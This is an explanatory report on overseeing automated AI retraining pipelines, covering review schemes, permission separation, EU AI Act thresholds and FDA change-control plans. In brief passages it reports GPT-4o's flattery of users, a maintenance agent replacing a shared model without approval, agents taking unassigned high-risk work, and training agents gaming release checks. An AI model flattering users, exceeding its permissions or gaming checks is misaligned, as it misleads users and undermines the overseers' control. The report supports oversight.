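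OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

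More trial users would probably not have prevented this. Among other things, the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also used to reward the model. If people like flattery in the moment, a flattering model does well in both. A release check needs some measures that training doesn't use, such as whether users still think the advice was good a month later.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even when user trials look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. These changes give human judgement more power to stop a release, which is hard to combine with updates every few hours.

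### Who should approve updates?

Jackson and colleagues report one update every five hours for Cursor's coding agent. A pipeline running at that pace produces about 34 updates a week. The table assumes that a reviewer needs two hours for each update to read the test results, look through a sample of the agent's runs and try the new version.

| Scheme | Reviews per week | Hours per week | Main weakness |
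|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every update | 34 | 68 | Updates wait for a reviewer |
| A person approves only updates outside preset limits | 3 to 4, if 10% are outside | About 7 | Harms that no limit covers get through |
| A person audits three updates after release | 3 | 6 | Users meet a fault before the auditor does |

Approving every update would take nearly two full-time reviewers. If they don't work weekends and each update needs data from the last one, the pipeline would stop from Friday evening until Monday. Limiting each review to 15 minutes would cut the load to eight and a half hours a week, but leave little time to notice subtle problems. The company could instead release only one update a day, which would take 14 hours of review a week and leave the live model up to a day behind.

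Preset limits reduce reviewers' work only if false alarms are rare. Suppose the release check has 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. About 64% of harmless updates would set off at least one alarm, giving reviewers 22 cases a week. Cutting each rate to 0.5% would reduce this to about three cases, but the tests would miss more real losses unless they were also made larger. A person should review some changes regardless of the scores, including a new data source, tool, or base model, or a different reward. Lonkar recommends human review for changes with a large or unclear impact, and warns against relying only on an AI classifier to enforce rules that the system must never break.

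Auditing three of 34 updates gives a 9% chance of checking any particular one. A fault in the weights often persists in later versions, so missing the update that introduced it is less worrying. With evenly spaced audits, an auditor would check a version containing a lasting fault within 56 hours. By then, the pipeline could have made another 11 updates on top of the faulty one.

Combining preset limits with regular audits looks like the best use of limited time. The limits deal with known risks before release, and the auditors can look for problems nobody has thought to measure. The reviewers need the authority to stop a release on a judgement they can't yet back with numbers, because OpenAI overrode that kind of warning.

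### Permissions and records

Irregular's experiments showed how permission to train and permission to deploy can together lead to a change that nobody approved. A pipeline can divide the work among three accounts. The training account can create adapters but can't install them. The testing account holds the hidden tasks and signs a verdict for each adapter. The deployment account installs only adapters with a signed pass. The pipeline can also let monitoring software restore an earlier approved version without asking, because a delay would harm users, but not let it install a new version.

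Schröder's examiner, for example, checks each adapter's digest, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the weights. It then signs its result with a key that the training software doesn't have, so the training software can't forge a pass or swap in another adapter. But the same people ran both programs, so the signature doesn't protect against tampering by the operators.

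To reconstruct an update, an investigator needs the adapter, the record of its base model, data and settings, the random seed, and the versions of the training code and verifier. The record should also show the test tasks and results, who or what approved the release, and which users received it and when. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* adds all the model's other dependencies, such as search indexes, because an old adapter may not work properly with a new index. A year of 34-megabyte adapters, one every five hours, would take up only about 60 gigabytes, but the training examples and logs would probably need much more space.

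The record should also include the reasons for each change. In GRASP, every instruction has a note of the failure that prompted it, the test score that justified it and the instruction it replaced. A reviewer can trace a behavior to one edit and undo that edit. An adapter update may mix thousands of training examples, so its record can help a reviewer narrow the search but seldom shows which example caused the behavior.

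### The case for and against full automation

Supporters of full automation can point out that people approved the GPT-4o update. A program applies the same standard every time, even when a launch is due. It can also release a correction within hours, while waiting for human approval leaves users with a known fault for longer. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a well-designed automatic check can reject useless updates without slowing progress much.

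The main argument against fully automatic release is that an automatic check covers only what someone chose to measure. Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that their own guarantees don't protect behavior outside the tested categories. A person who tries the model can notice something the checks don't measure, as OpenAI's testers did. Automatic release also gives a training agent an incentive to find weaknesses in the check, and leaves nobody in a position to question a suspiciously good score.

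How much of the decision to automate depends on what the agent can do. Full automation is easiest to defend for an adapter with one narrow job, whose results a program can check and whose actions people can undo. It is hardest to defend for a shared base model, or for an agent that moves money or gives personal advice. In either case, people should keep control of the hidden tests, the limits and the reference version, because a pipeline that can change those can pass any check.

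## What does the law require when a model is retrained?

In the European Union, training an adapter almost never makes a company legally responsible for the underlying model, because the threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original. The EU has postponed stricter rules for systems used for purposes such as hiring and medicine to December 2027 and August 2028. Under those rules, an unplanned change can require a new assessment. Both the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let a company describe future updates in advance and then make them without a new assessment each time, which suits an automated pipeline.

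### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) has had to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic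 operations) used to train the original model.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate this number as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. The threshold is some 500,000 times higher than the fine-tuning run. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so the company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. An adapter is even further away, because it takes less computation to train.

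If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 70,000 times the compute used in the example run. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

For models with systemic risk, the count also includes the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't public, even examples that the pipeline later discards. Suppose a pipeline generates 100 million tokens with the model it is training and keeps the best 10 million. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one, so the total is a little over four times the training run alone. For a small adapter, this increase makes no practical difference.

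A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including risk assessment, and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls outside these obligations. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A small adapter that gave a model a dangerous new ability could still, in theory, meet the underlying test of significant change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through its developer's online service, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case judgement and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

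The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Articles 51 to 55, which set out the main duties of model providers.

### Do successive updates add up?

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so an update doesn't create a new model. The developer must still keep the documentation current. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

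For other companies, the guidelines compare the threshold with the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether to add up the compute from a series of modifications. Adding it up wouldn't change the outcome for most pipelines. A pipeline that trained the example model on 10 million tokens every five hours would take about 285 years to reach 5 trillion tokens.

Whether the threshold applies to each update or to their total could matter for the largest pipelines. Cursor's loop for its coding agent used billions of tokens of user interactions per update. A pipeline that trained on 3 billion tokens every five hours would pass the threshold of 5 trillion in just under a year, although each update would be far below it.

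When each version starts from the last, adding the updates together seems closer to the rule's purpose, since the final model contains all the changes. If each update were counted separately, a company could avoid the threshold by splitting one large training job into many small ones. The case for adding them together is weaker when a pipeline discards its adapter and trains a new one from the original base model, because the new adapter doesn't build on the old weights.

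### When does retraining a high-risk system require a new assessment?

Strict rules can apply to an agent even when its operator is not the provider of the underlying model. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as deciding who gets a job, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

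*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, explains how the Act treats later changes to a system. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

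CERRE works through several changes to a tool that screens job applicants for a shop.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Using the tool for staff promotions as well, with new company data and video analysis | Probably, if the initial assessment did not anticipate it |
| Retraining periodically on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
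| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, even though nobody retrains the model |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Depends on what the initial assessment anticipated |

The second row describes what many automated pipelines do. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) likewise covers only unplanned changes. According to CERRE, the changes also have to stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, so it isn't enough for the provider to write that the model will be retrained every night.

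This arrangement offers some protection against small losses that add up, because each update is compared with the system as originally assessed rather than with last night's version. Hamm and Zhang recommend a similar fixed reference for release checks. Providers can also choose a broader initial assessment, which leaves room for more updates, but they then need evidence that the system will remain acceptable across all of them.

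Unplanned retraining would be harder to defend. If a maintenance agent replaced a shared model, as one did in Irregular's experiment, and a service using that model screened job applicants, the company might have substantially modified a high-risk system without anyone deciding to.

Assessing each system separately can also miss problems that retraining one system causes in others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients under a plan approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the other systems may work less well even though they haven't changed. Agents that pass results to one another could fail in the same way.

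A company can also take on a provider's duties without training anything. If it builds a recruiting tool by writing prompts for a general-purpose chat system, the new purpose makes the tool high-risk, and the company becomes its provider. CERRE notes that this rule fits agents poorly, because an agent with broad access might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

It is uncertain how the Act treats a trial that sends some users to an unreleased version of a general-purpose model. The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run real-world tests under a regulated procedure, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

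### What did the 2026 amendments change?

The Omnibus did not change Articles 3(23) and 43(4) but postponed the dates when they take practical effect. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive purposes, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

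CERRE suggests that this guidance should include criteria, possibly with numerical thresholds, and lists of changes that do and don't count. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input for the series and would benefit from predictable rules, though the paper's author takes sole responsibility for it.

The Omnibus also helps companies that modify someone else's system. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where relevant. This requirement doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

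### Planned updates to medical devices in the United States

The FDA has a more developed version of the same idea, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without the separate authorisation that each significant change would otherwise need. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

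Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to connect each foreseeable update to procedures for data, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and monitoring, and then carry out the updates exactly as planned.

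The manufacturer of a device that flags urgent chest scans might say in its plan that it will retrain the model every month on scans from the same types of machine, test it on a hidden set of images, and release it only if, in every age group, it misses no more urgent cases than the authorised version. Changing the device to detect a new disease would probably require a new submission.

The steps in this example could all run without a person, so the approach seems compatible in principle with an automated pipeline. It isn't clear whether the FDA has authorised any plan under which a device retrains itself and releases the result without human review. A manufacturer that asked for this would have to convince the FDA that its tests could replace a reviewer's judgement, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can have a fault despite good test results.

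### Company rules on retesting

Some AI companies have set their own rules for when further training requires new safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had advanced by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

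The time limits catch a long series of updates that are each too small to matter, which the EU's compute threshold does not. They are still loose for a fast pipeline, since one that updates every five hours would release about 440 versions in three months and 880 in six. These frameworks also focus on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they were not designed to detect an agent that has started granting unreasonable refunds.

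### Which kind of rule suits small, frequent updates?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts. The European Commission chose one partly for that reason, though it called compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The threshold is nearly useless as a safety test for adapters, because fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples takes little compute and can weaken a model's refusals. It works better for deciding who must document a model, since the aim there is to spare thousands of small developers the paperwork.

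Rules based on intended purpose focus scrutiny on the systems whose mistakes do the most harm. A nightly update to a hiring tool deserves more scrutiny than an update to a tool that suggests film titles, whatever the size of the training run. But a tool's purpose usually stays the same from one update to the next, so knowing the purpose doesn't help identify which update made the hiring tool unfair.

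*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge how far a modified model has changed. A regulator could measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or estimate it from proxies such as the compute and data used. The study informed the Commission's guidelines, which use a proxy.

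Two training runs on the same data can produce different answers, as happened with Schröder's adapters, so a rule that counted every changed answer would flag harmless updates. The rule would have to set its limit above this random variation and give more weight to changes that matter, such as the model answering a request it used to refuse. Someone outside the training process would also have to keep the test questions secret.

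For frequent small updates, the best approach is probably to decide which systems need strict control based on their purpose, then measure each update's behaviour against limits agreed in advance. The EU's exception for planned changes and the FDA's plans both allow this. How well it works depends largely on how specific regulators require the limits to be. Almost any update would satisfy a plan to "maintain performance". A pipeline can enforce the limits on every update if the plan names the tests, the groups of people to check separately and the largest acceptable drop in performance.
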